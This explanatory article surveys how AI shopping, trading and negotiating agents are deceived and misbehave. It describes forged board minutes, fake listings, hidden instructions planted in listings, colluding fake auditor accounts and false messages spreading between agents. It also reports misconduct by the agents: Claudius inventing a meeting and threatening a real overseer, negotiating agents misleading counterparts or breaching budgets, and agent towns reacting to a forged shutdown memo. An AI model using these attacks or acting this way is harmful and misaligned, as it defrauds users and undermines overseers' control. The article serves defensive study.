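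The new version had probably become better at ordinary trading, as it had in Anthropic's offices, but it still lost its stock. It is unclear whether it had also become harder to deceive. Barry had deceived the earlier version with a false rule, while Long needed forged documents to deceive the new one, but by then the journalists had also had a week of practice. Stern describes the successful attacks but doesn't count the failed ones, so we can't compare how often attacks succeeded against each version.

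The forged documents may not have been the only cause of the second collapse. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once, had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions ordinary users get. Showing the same forged minutes to a fresh copy of the agent, with no history of long conversations, could separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

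Huang and colleagues say that a human seller would have rejected the newsroom's tricks, which is plausible for the forged minutes. The document came from the customers who would get free goods, and it suddenly abolished the business's purpose. A new shop assistant might be unsure what to make of it, but would surely phone the owner before giving away the stock.

### Why a second reader did not help

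The newsroom losses differ from the example of the 60 credits because the customers persuaded Claudius to stop asking for payment, rather than pretending to have paid. A payment check would therefore have found nothing wrong. Payment links protect a shop against a customer who promises $3 and never sends it, but they don't help once the agent has agreed to a price of zero.

Claudius needed to know who was entitled to change the shop's prices. Its original instructions described it as the owner of the machine. A real owner would know whether the business had a board, because the owner or the owner's lawyer would have set it up. But when someone presented Claudius with a certificate and a list of directors, it apparently had no list of its own to compare them with.

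Seymour's job was to provide a second opinion, but its opinion was not independent. It learned about the board from Claudius, which had learned about it from Long, and both agents relied on the same forgery. They also ran on the same model, so they were likely to make the same mistake. A weaker agent that could contact Andon Labs directly would have been a better check than a stronger agent with only the PDF. The forged minutes also removed the powers of the only other agent that could have objected.

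Waiting a day would have done little harm. If the minutes had been genuine, some journalists would have paid for snacks that the board wanted them to have for free, and the shop could have refunded them. The minutes were forged, and the shop lost its stock by obeying them immediately. An agent can see that waiting risks less than obeying without estimating the chance that the document is real. The same reasoning applies to Barry's rule, because a shop that had really broken a disclosure rule could have stopped the disclosure and kept charging for crisps.

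The problem extends beyond vending machines. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that owners and other people could reach by email and on Discord, a chat platform. Their methods included impersonation.

### The cost of refusing

An agent could avoid nearly all of these losses by refusing any currency, document or instruction it didn't recognise. It would also turn away honest customers. Return to the 60 credits for goods worth $40, and suppose that the shop can accept every such offer, refuse every one, or accept only when a trial redemption works. Using the same invented success rates as before, and ignoring the cost of the trial, the shop's average gain per offer is:

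| Policy | Half of customers honest | Nine in ten honest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all credits | $0 | $0 |
| Accept all credits | −$10.00 | +$14.00 |
| Accept if a trial redemption works | +$8.50 | +$16.90 |

If nine in ten customers are honest, refusing everyone costs the shop $14 per offer compared with accepting everyone. But accepting all credits will probably attract people who have invented some, much as the newsroom's free goods attracted more requests, so the honest share may fall. The trial redemption does better than either policy in both columns, and it makes the shop a less attractive target.

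Claudius's shop gave out store credits, and Seymour doubled their number. A customer who offered to pay in credits might well have really had them, and the shop should have had a record of the credits it issued. An agent that refused them because they weren't dollars would have broken the shop's promises.

Claudius sometimes made the opposite error. In the first phase, a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic counts this as a missed opportunity, which on those figures was worth $85. The customer may have been joking, but with the payment links of the second phase, Claudius could have asked for the $100 in advance and bought the drinks only after the customer paid.

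Claudius could also be too suspicious of real authority. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius sounded annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. Because Claudius distrusted somebody with the standing to correct it and relied on a person and a meeting it had made up, telling an agent like this to be more suspicious wouldn't necessarily make it suspicious of the right things.

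A legal claim that sounds absurd can also be true. In the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour was enthusiastic and drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would simply pay the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this kind of contract, and Seymour cancelled it.

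The Onion Futures Act is real, but it sounds no more likely than the invented Geneva Coffee Convention, and an agent trained to dismiss strange treaties might have dismissed it too. Anthropic doesn't report that Seymour looked the law up before cancelling, so the agents may have got this right because they believed what they were told, a habit that led to mistakes elsewhere. Claudius had a web browser by then, and a quick search would have found the onion law. A search for the coffee treaty should have found nothing, at least before Microsoft wrote about it.

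## Fake bargains, planted instructions and false claims that spread between agents

Claudius dealt with its swindlers in conversation, where it could question them. A shopping agent does much of its reading before it talks to anyone. It reads search results, product descriptions, ratings and reviews, nearly all of which sellers write or influence. A dishonest seller can put a lie in a listing once, and every agent that looks at the listing will read it.

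The deception may be a false fact, such as an invented award or an impossible price, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in text the agent reads. In the shopping tests so far, the strongest models mostly ignore planted instructions, but many of them are still misled by false facts.

### A simulated market with lying sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built to study agents on both sides of a sale. In the larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and contractors in another. A customer's agent searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives priced offers and pays for the one it prefers.

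Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as a plate of flautas at a place with live music. The researchers score a purchase in dollars as:

value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the customer gets everything on the list and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, so if flautas cost $11 on average, the customer values the right meal at $22. If the list also includes live music, an agent that pays $13 at a restaurant with music gains $9 for its customer, while one that pays $8 at a restaurant without it loses the whole $8. An agent that looks only at prices will therefore make many deals at a loss.

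With honest sellers, the better models did this fairly well. When the software gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for the market. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but they and the other commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu.

The researchers then had some businesses lie in their descriptions. They count six strategies, including an honest description used as a control. Some businesses invented awards and certificates, some invented reviews and large numbers of happy customers, and some frightened readers with stories of food poisoning at competitors. The last two strategies were prompt injections, a basic instruction to choose the business and a stronger version written as an emergency warning against its rivals.

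Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, usually averaging fewer than one payment out of a possible three to the lying business, although Gemini's average reached 1.6 in the restaurant market under the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often led them to send all their payments to the lying business, and invented awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

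Another open model, Qwen3-14B, paid lying businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay any business. Ranking models by money lost to fraud would therefore place it among the best. The measure also counts payments to lying businesses rather than what customers lost. A customer may still get the flautas and live band they wanted from a restaurant that lied about an award.

### Taking the first offer

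Honest sellers could gain far more by replying quickly than the liars gained from the better models. Bansal and colleagues found that agents chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. They put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but in their best case it was only 4.5 times, with GPT-4.1 taking the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, so the model that best resisted the lies was also among the worst at comparing offers.

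How much this costs the customer depends on how different the offers are. Suppose three restaurants all meet the customer's needs, and their prices fall independently and evenly between $8 and $14. An agent that always takes the first offer pays $11 on average. One that waits for all three and takes the cheapest pays:

8 + (14 − 8)/4 = $9.50

Waiting for the other two offers saves $1.50 a meal, which is worthwhile if they arrive in a few seconds. There is no saving if all three offers are the same.

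The researchers used three identical businesses in a related test of whether agents favoured those near the top of the search results, but they don't clearly say whether the offers in the speed test were also identical. If they were, taking the first one was a harmless way to break a tie, and the test can't show that agents turn down better offers that arrive late. The researchers do claim that agents do this, and they may well be right, but the evidence comes mostly from a different experiment.

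In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied how many search results an agent saw. Going from three results to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, although more choice should help a careful shopper, or at least do no harm. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings.) Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. The researchers suggest that a longer list brings in more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early, and the agent then accepts an early offer that doesn't suit the customer.

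List position had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which picked each of the three identical businesses about equally often. Qwen3-4B picked the last one listed 57.1 per cent of the time among restaurants and 66.7 per cent among contractors.

### A bargain no honest shop could offer

The restaurants that lied in the market boasted, but they didn't offer impossible prices. Slobodan Manić tested such prices in November 2026 and described the test on No Hacks and then in Search Engine Journal. He sent nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to buy six kinds of Christmas present, 6,156 times in total. Each model could search the listings, ask the user a question and buy.

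For each present, the models chose from ten invented listings that differed only in one selling point each, such as a higher rating, an award, a lower price or a full refund. In 3,240 of the shopping trips, one of the ten was a fake bargain, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. The fake candle, for example, cost $6 and had a rating of 5.0 from 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake in 37 per cent of these trips.

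| Model | Company's tier | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | top | 0 of 360 (0%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | top | 57 of 360 (16%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | top | 80 of 360 (22%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | fast | 140 of 360 (39%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | fast | 152 of 359 (42%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | middle | 172 of 360 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | middle | 179 of 360 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet | middle | 206 of 360 (57%) |
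| Claude Haiku | fast | 216 of 360 (60%) |

A shopper who picked a listing at random would have bought the fake 10 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine models bought it more often than that, so the fake attracted them. The most expensive model from each company did best, but OpenAI's and Google's cheapest models bought the fake less often than their mid-priced ones.

It is fair to ask whether buying the $6 candle was really a mistake, since a buyer who loses $6 hasn't lost much. Suppose the user values a good candle at $40 and could certainly get one for $24, which is a gain of $16. If the cheap listing is genuine with probability *q*, and the user gets nothing when it isn't, it is the better choice only if:

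40*q* − 6 > 16, which means *q* > 0.55

So the agent should buy only if the offer is more likely than not to be genuine. That is hard to believe when the shop charges a quarter of the lowest competing price and shows almost no dissatisfied customers out of 39,000. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a dishonest shop will misuse the user's card details, and that the user will have no present to give on Christmas Day. A user might still want to risk $6, but the agent could have asked first.

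The wording of the request made a large difference. The models bought the fake in 19 per cent of trips when the user stated no preference, in 40 per cent when the user wanted the very best and in 53 per cent when the user wanted the best value. Asking for the best value is normal, and a human assistant would hardly take it as permission to buy from a fraudulent shop. The fake looked best to anyone who compared price and rating and took both as true.

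The fake's position in the list also mattered. Manić shuffled the listings so that each came first equally often, and the models bought the fake 65 per cent of the time when it came first and 34 per cent when it came elsewhere. In the simulated market, the better models ignored position. The two results may not conflict, because the tests used different models and Manić's figure pools all nine, so a few of them could account for most of the effect.

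He also ran every shelf without the fake. The listing with a 4.9-star rating then won 78 per cent of purchases, the one with a genuinely lower price won 16 per cent, and the one offering a full refund won 4 per cent. The listing with a crossed-out "was" price, a common tactic with human shoppers, won once in 2,915 purchases. Choosing by rating is reasonable when listings are honest, but a dishonest seller could exploit it by inventing a high rating.

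### Why zero out of 360 is not immunity

Claude Opus never bought the fake. Manić doesn't know why, but guesses that Anthropic's training made it look for fakes like this. If the trips were independent and each had the same chance of ending in a fake purchase, zero purchases in 360 trips would be good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.8 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would buy at least one fake more than 95 per cent of the time. But all 360 trips used the same type of fake. A fake seller with a price 20 per cent below the others, 600 reviews and a rating of 4.9 would be much harder to spot, and this test did not include one.

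*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security test in which models attack one another over several turns, shows the risk of choosing a model based on one result. When attackers used fabricated authority to try to get a paper accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 never gave in during 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 gave in once and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in 26 times. The order reversed when the models had to keep a password secret. Opus leaked it in 30 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In one exchange, Opus refused a direct request for the password, then included it while explaining something else.

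Manić's test cost $69.97 in model fees and has several limits. The shops were invented, and the models could not inspect a website or search a company register. He called the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add their own checks. The work has not been peer-reviewed, though he published every request and answer so that others can check his counts. The test also had no human shoppers. Many people buy from fraudulent shops, and without a comparison we don't know whether 37 per cent is worse than a hurried person would do.

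### Planted orders in listings

One listing on every shelf carried a note, hidden from people, that told AI models to choose it. Agents bought that listing on 14 of 6,156 trips, and all 14 purchases were by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The fake bargain succeeded about 160 times as often per trip. These results alone would suggest that a dishonest seller gains more from inventing reviews than from hiding instructions.

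A single note with fixed wording is a weak attack, though. Attackers can keep rewriting their notes until one works, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people did this. Their attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate for any model, and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. The organisers listed 37 harmful behaviours for attackers to try to cause. Attackers still got Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of them at least once, and got Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to carry out all 37.

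The coffee market didn't show whether a few tactics cause most of the losses, and these figures help a little. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and 0.5 per cent of them succeeded. Those roughly 60 successes were spread over 13 behaviours, while the other 24 had none, so its failures were somewhat concentrated. The competition's published rates don't show how often a successful attack works a second time.

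General ability doesn't explain very well why attacks succeed more often against some models than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi.

### Suspicion without a question

In Manić's test, models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. Before buying an air fryer from an invented shop, Claude Sonnet wrote that the price "could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that", although the data included nine competing prices that were several times higher.

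The 137 purchases make up 43 per cent of the 315 doubtful cases, slightly more than the 37 per cent for all trips with a fake. This suggests that a written doubt is poor evidence that the model will stop. It doesn't show that doubting makes a model more likely to buy, because some of the models don't show their reasoning, so the 315 cases are a minimum and an unrepresentative group.

The models had a tool for asking the user questions, and in those 315 cases they used it ten times, always to ask about the size of the slippers. So they could recognise at least one kind of missing information as a reason to ask. None of them asked whether the user wanted to risk buying from a shop that might not exist, although this would have taken one message and the user was the right person to decide.

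Agents can also avoid harm without recognising the attack. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test that runs agents in working software, gives separate scores for avoiding harm and for recognising the attack. Against planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 for safe outcomes but below 25 for recognition. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar outcome scores but only about 46 and 49 for recognition. *AgentCanary* suggests that some safe outcomes may come from agents that do little or leave part of the task undone. Such agents may well stop being safe when asked to be more thorough.

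Someone who runs a shopping agent can't judge it by its reasoning alone or its actions alone. Checking the reasoning for signs of suspicion would have missed the runs in which Sonnet 4.5 stayed safe without noticing anything wrong, and it would have given false reassurance about the 137 fakes that models doubted but still bought.

### How one message travels through many agents

A fake listing has to deceive each shopper separately, but when agents can write to one another, a false message can reach agents the attacker has never contacted. The attacker only needs to send one agent a message that asks it to do something with its tools and then write to another agent. If the first agent complies, the second receives a message from an agent it already works with rather than from a stranger.

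Whether the message keeps going depends on two numbers. Let *k* be how many other agents each complying agent writes to, and *p* the chance that an agent which gets the message complies. Each complying agent then produces *kp* new ones on average. If *kp* is below 1 the message tends to die out, and if it is above 1 it can spread until it runs out of new agents. When every agent writes to three others, *p* only has to exceed one third. When every agent writes to just one, the message travels in a single chain, and the expected number of agents that comply before one refuses is:

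*p* / (1 − *p*)

That is one agent if *p* is 0.5, nine if it is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and paid one another. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history.

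In one attack, the researchers messaged a single agent, asking it to hand over private data about its principal's wallet and pass the request on. The agent did both, and so did the next five, each of which chose its own target. The message then came back to the first agent and went on circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals would have had to pay for.

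The test group for this attack was six of the 100 or more agents on the platform, and all six complied. If each agent decided independently with the same probability of complying, that probability was very likely above 60 per cent, since at 60 per cent all six would comply less than one time in twenty. However, these agents had reason to trust colleagues on a company platform, and some of them ran on old models. Microsoft Research doesn't say which models the six used.

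### When agents supply the evidence

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as the message spreads, but a second attack on the platform suggests that it can rise. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to upvote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some invented supporting details, including a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

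The agent that made the original post also wrote 108 of the comments in this thread, and most of the agents had learned of the matter from the thread itself. The number of comments was therefore a bad measure of the evidence, and so was the number of agents. An agent that came late to the thread saw dozens of comments and what looked like several witnesses, so it seemed to have more reason to believe the claim than the first reader did.

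The researchers also attacked agents that tried to be careful. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three wrote to the same agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that checked the story was asking the attacker. Many agents complied. One sent a summary of its private conversations with five real contacts, including times and message counts. Another let the attacker add text to its system prompt, where it would keep affecting the agent after the conversation ended.

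Simple arithmetic shows what went wrong. Suppose a real audit is three times as likely as a fake one to produce a convincing message. Messages from three independent auditors would multiply the odds of a real audit by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If one person wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, and the odds rise only by a factor of three. In one case all three messages arrived within eight seconds, which should have raised suspicion. Seymour Cash had the same trouble with the forged board minutes. Asking for verification helps only if the agent can ask someone the attacker doesn't control.

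A few agents did refuse. One of them wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", which is about right.

A fourth attack hid the source of the request. The researchers told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the researchers' message, so a filter that searched for copies of that message would have found none. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and a disability accommodation, and the first agent passed all of this back. The second agent had no way to see that anyone else was involved.

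Microsoft Research goes a little too far in concluding that the reliability of a single agent doesn't predict how a network will behave. If every agent on the platform had refused to disclose private data to colleagues, the wallet attack would have stopped at the first agent. But testing one agent with one stranger would have missed the smear and the three false auditors, because both depended on what other agents appeared to think.

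Good habits could spread the same way. After some of the attacks, an agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports this as an early sign of resistance, but it had no comparable platform without the manifesto, so the agents might also have refused because they had already seen the attacks. Microsoft Research gives no success rates for any of the attacks, so its report that "many complied" shows that the attacks can work but not how often.

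### Eight towns and a forged memo

The company Emergence AI tested newer models for longer. Inc. Russia reports that it set up eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Seven towns ran on a single model each, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, voted, built tools, kept memories and could change their town's constitution if 70 per cent agreed. Most towns ran for 16 days. The town on Grok 4.3 lasted less than four because all its agents ran out of energy, so the attacks reached only the other seven towns.

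The first attack came in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. The agents received a message from an unknown sender with a link to a harmful page, then a similar one that seemed to come from a neighbour, and finally a message that contained the harmful instructions itself. Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned the others. Some then went on using the harmful material, and a few saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information.

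Saving it was probably the worse mistake, because an agent can use the sender's name to decide how much to trust a stranger's message, while a note in its own memory looks like something it has already learned. One agent tried to open the harmful link again about 46 hours after the attack ended, which a test of only the agents' first reactions would have missed.

On the tenth day, every agent saw a memo forged in the name of the town's administrator, which claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town's agents checked the claim before acting on it. The town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash passed an act to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several more constitutional changes, including one that abolished the central bank.

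Some agents in the DeepSeek town did look into the memo, and they published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes. The agents in the Claude Opus 4.8 town took two days. These times aren't enough to rank the models, because Emergence AI ran each town only once and warns against drawing conclusions about how often such things happen. The mixed town gives another reason for caution, since some agents that committed dozens of harmful acts a day among copies of themselves committed almost none alongside other models.

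The false claim kept circulating in the DeepSeek town after it was corrected. The memo had reached all ten agents at once, and by the time anyone refuted it, they had nearly three hours of messages and plans that assumed it was true. An agent that read the correction would still see the claim again in its neighbours' posts, and perhaps in its own notes.

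## How agents bargain over prices and contract terms

An agent can sell below cost to an ordinary customer even when no one deceives it. Researchers therefore need to know how well an agent bargains with a counterpart who only wants a good price before they can tell whether deception makes it bargain worse. Several groups have measured this. In some tests the agents captured almost nothing for their principals, and in others they created more value than pairs of business students did. The choice of model explains part of the difference, but the design of each test seems to explain a good deal of it too.

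### Keeping to a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products across electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and it had orders not to sell below that cost. The researchers tested each product with five buyer budgets. For a product that retailed at $1,000 and cost the seller $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The $560 budget is below the seller's cost, so the agents should end the negotiation without a deal.

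| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, since a higher budget hardly constrains them. Sellers mostly sold at a loss when the buyer's budget was below cost. In that situation, Qwen2.5-7B did so almost 18.5 per cent of the time, and even o4-mini did so occasionally, though it never sold below cost at the other budget levels.

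Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent, which had been told to get a discount, bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone, spending $400 more than the buyer had hoped to spend.

Models that bargained well did not necessarily keep to their limits. o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer, yet it exceeded its budget about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3. Some of these breaches may be measurement errors, because the agents bargained in free text and GPT-4o had to infer the latest price and whether the buyer had accepted it. "I could perhaps see $900" might or might not be an acceptance, and a few misreadings would matter when breach rates are only 1 or 2 per cent.

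### Paying more because the money is there

Some buyers knew the retail price but paid more because their budget was 120 per cent of it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began with the seller asking about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless strictly necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, and the buyer agreed. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did this, but the other four all did at least sometimes.

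Paying more than the retail price is hard to excuse as bad luck or the result of a tough opponent, because anyone who knows that a phone retails at $1,000 can refuse to pay $1,100 without any skill at haggling.

The researchers also found that buyers with more money bargained less. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels, and the richest buyers tended to accept any price within their budget. The budget limits themselves probably explain part of this gap, since a buyer with $850 needs a discount of at least 15 per cent to make a valid purchase of a $1,000 product. The comparison between budgets of $1,000 and $1,200 is fairer because both allow any price up to retail, and the overpayments at $1,200 suggest that the extra money itself led to worse results.

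An agent that treats its budget as a target loses money for the buyer it represents. If a warehouse's budget is more than a forklift is worth to it, for example, an agent that spends the full budget will overpay.

Other agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, especially when it had a small budget. The principal at least keeps the money in such cases, and "no deal" is the right result when the budget is below cost. But a competent buyer would have reached that result in three or four messages.

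### One buyer behind nearly all the losses

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Yale. Each agent had one tool for binding offers and another for chat, so software could record every deal exactly without having to extract prices from prose. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings each negotiated over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Both sides could benefit from a deal in 400 of the listings, while in the other 200 the seller's reservation price was above the buyer's, so at least one side would lose money on any deal.

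| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Loss-making sales when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

The last column averages each seller's results over five buyers, but o3 was the buyer in about 50 of 55 loss-making sales across all the sellers. Each seller faced 200 hopeless listings with each buyer, or 1,000 in all, so GPT-4.1's average loss rate of 2.3 per cent means 23 losses. Its loss rate against o3 alone was 11.5 per cent, which is also 23 losses, so it had none in its 800 negotiations with the other buyers. All 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came against o3 too.

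This result is much closer to brittleness than most of the earlier ones, because only the buyer changed while the goods, limits and instructions stayed the same. A competent seller would refuse a price below its limit from any buyer, including o3. If GPT-4.1 had been tested against only the other four models, the test would have found no sales below its limit.

The Yale study also helps answer a question the coffee market left open, whether a stubborn buyer needs a strange story to get a seller to accept a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 per cent of coffee games against buyers with whimsical strategies, and in 9.5 per cent of the Yale negotiations with o3 where no deal fit both sides' limits. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the coffee sellers always had a profitable deal available. When the Yale negotiations had one too, every model broke its own limit less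 than 1 per cent of the time. Still, Gemini seems more likely to sell at a loss when it faces a persistent buyer and no deal is possible than when it faces an absurd argument. Reading the 50 transcripts would show whether o3 won by persistence or by saying something untrue.

o3's way of bargaining was distinctive. As a seller it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then gave ground faster than any of them. As a buyer it gave ground most slowly. One might expect such an agent to lose many deals, but as a buyer it closed 98 per cent of the possible ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and still closed only 86.4 per cent. With five models it is impossible to say how much of this comes from the opening offers, since the models differ in many other ways.

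Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale highlighted an analysis of 15,000 negotiations in a December round-up and described its subjects as "five leading AI models". This appears to be the same study, since the numbers match. If so, the description was badly out of date by December, because newer models had replaced all five.

### Knowing more and getting less

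In most real sales, one side knows more than the other. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) varied what each side knew. Each model bargained with a copy of itself for up to six rounds over goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In every round both sides named a price, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Sometimes both agents knew each other's reservation price, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only the range the other's came from. Every model played 80 games under each condition.

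In theory, an agent that alone knows the other's limit should capture most of the gains, but all five models did the opposite. The table shows each side's share of the gains, first when neither agent knew the other's limit and then when only that side did.

| Model | Seller, neither knows | Seller alone knows | Buyer, neither knows | Buyer alone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
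| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Accurate information about the other side's limit made every model worse off, both as buyer and as seller. The researchers think the informed agent drifts towards an extreme offer from the uninformed one. An invented example with their price ranges for rice shows how this could work. The seller's limit is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.50, but the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it opens at $1.20. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.50. If they meet halfway, the price is $1.85 and the seller gets 28 per cent of the gains. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit might ask for $3.00, the highest it could be. Meeting halfway then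 gives a price of $2.10, and the seller gets 56 per cent.

A person who faced this problem could bargain as if they didn't know. The drop therefore fits the definition of brittleness fairly well, even though nobody attacked the agents and the goods were very familiar.

The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without deceiving. They all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could go as low as $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents scored from 2.25 to 2.7 for credulity, which means they were slightly too trusting. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, and people might judge a market trader's "fair price" more leniently, but the models' scores were so similar that the overall pattern is probably right. Misleading the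 other side did not help, since the side that misled more still got the smaller share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents for profit, which made them better bargainers but less honest.

### What a weaker agent costs

The choice of agent can affect the price a buyer or seller gets. Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Compared with that baseline, buyers with a weaker agent paid up to about 2 per cent more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less with GPT-3.5.

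The researchers describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures are average payments, so the effect on profit would be larger. A seller who pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100 makes $20. If the price falls by 14 per cent to $86, the profit falls to $6.

Anthropic tested agents of unequal ability by having them trade its employees' real belongings. In the Project Deal market, 69 employees honoured the 186 deals their agents made. Anthropic also ran three more markets with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went for $65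 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

Here a weak agent cost buyers about as much as sellers, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a lopsided effect. This may be because the buyers in their study knew every product's retail price and could use it as an upper limit, while a broken bike has no known retail price.

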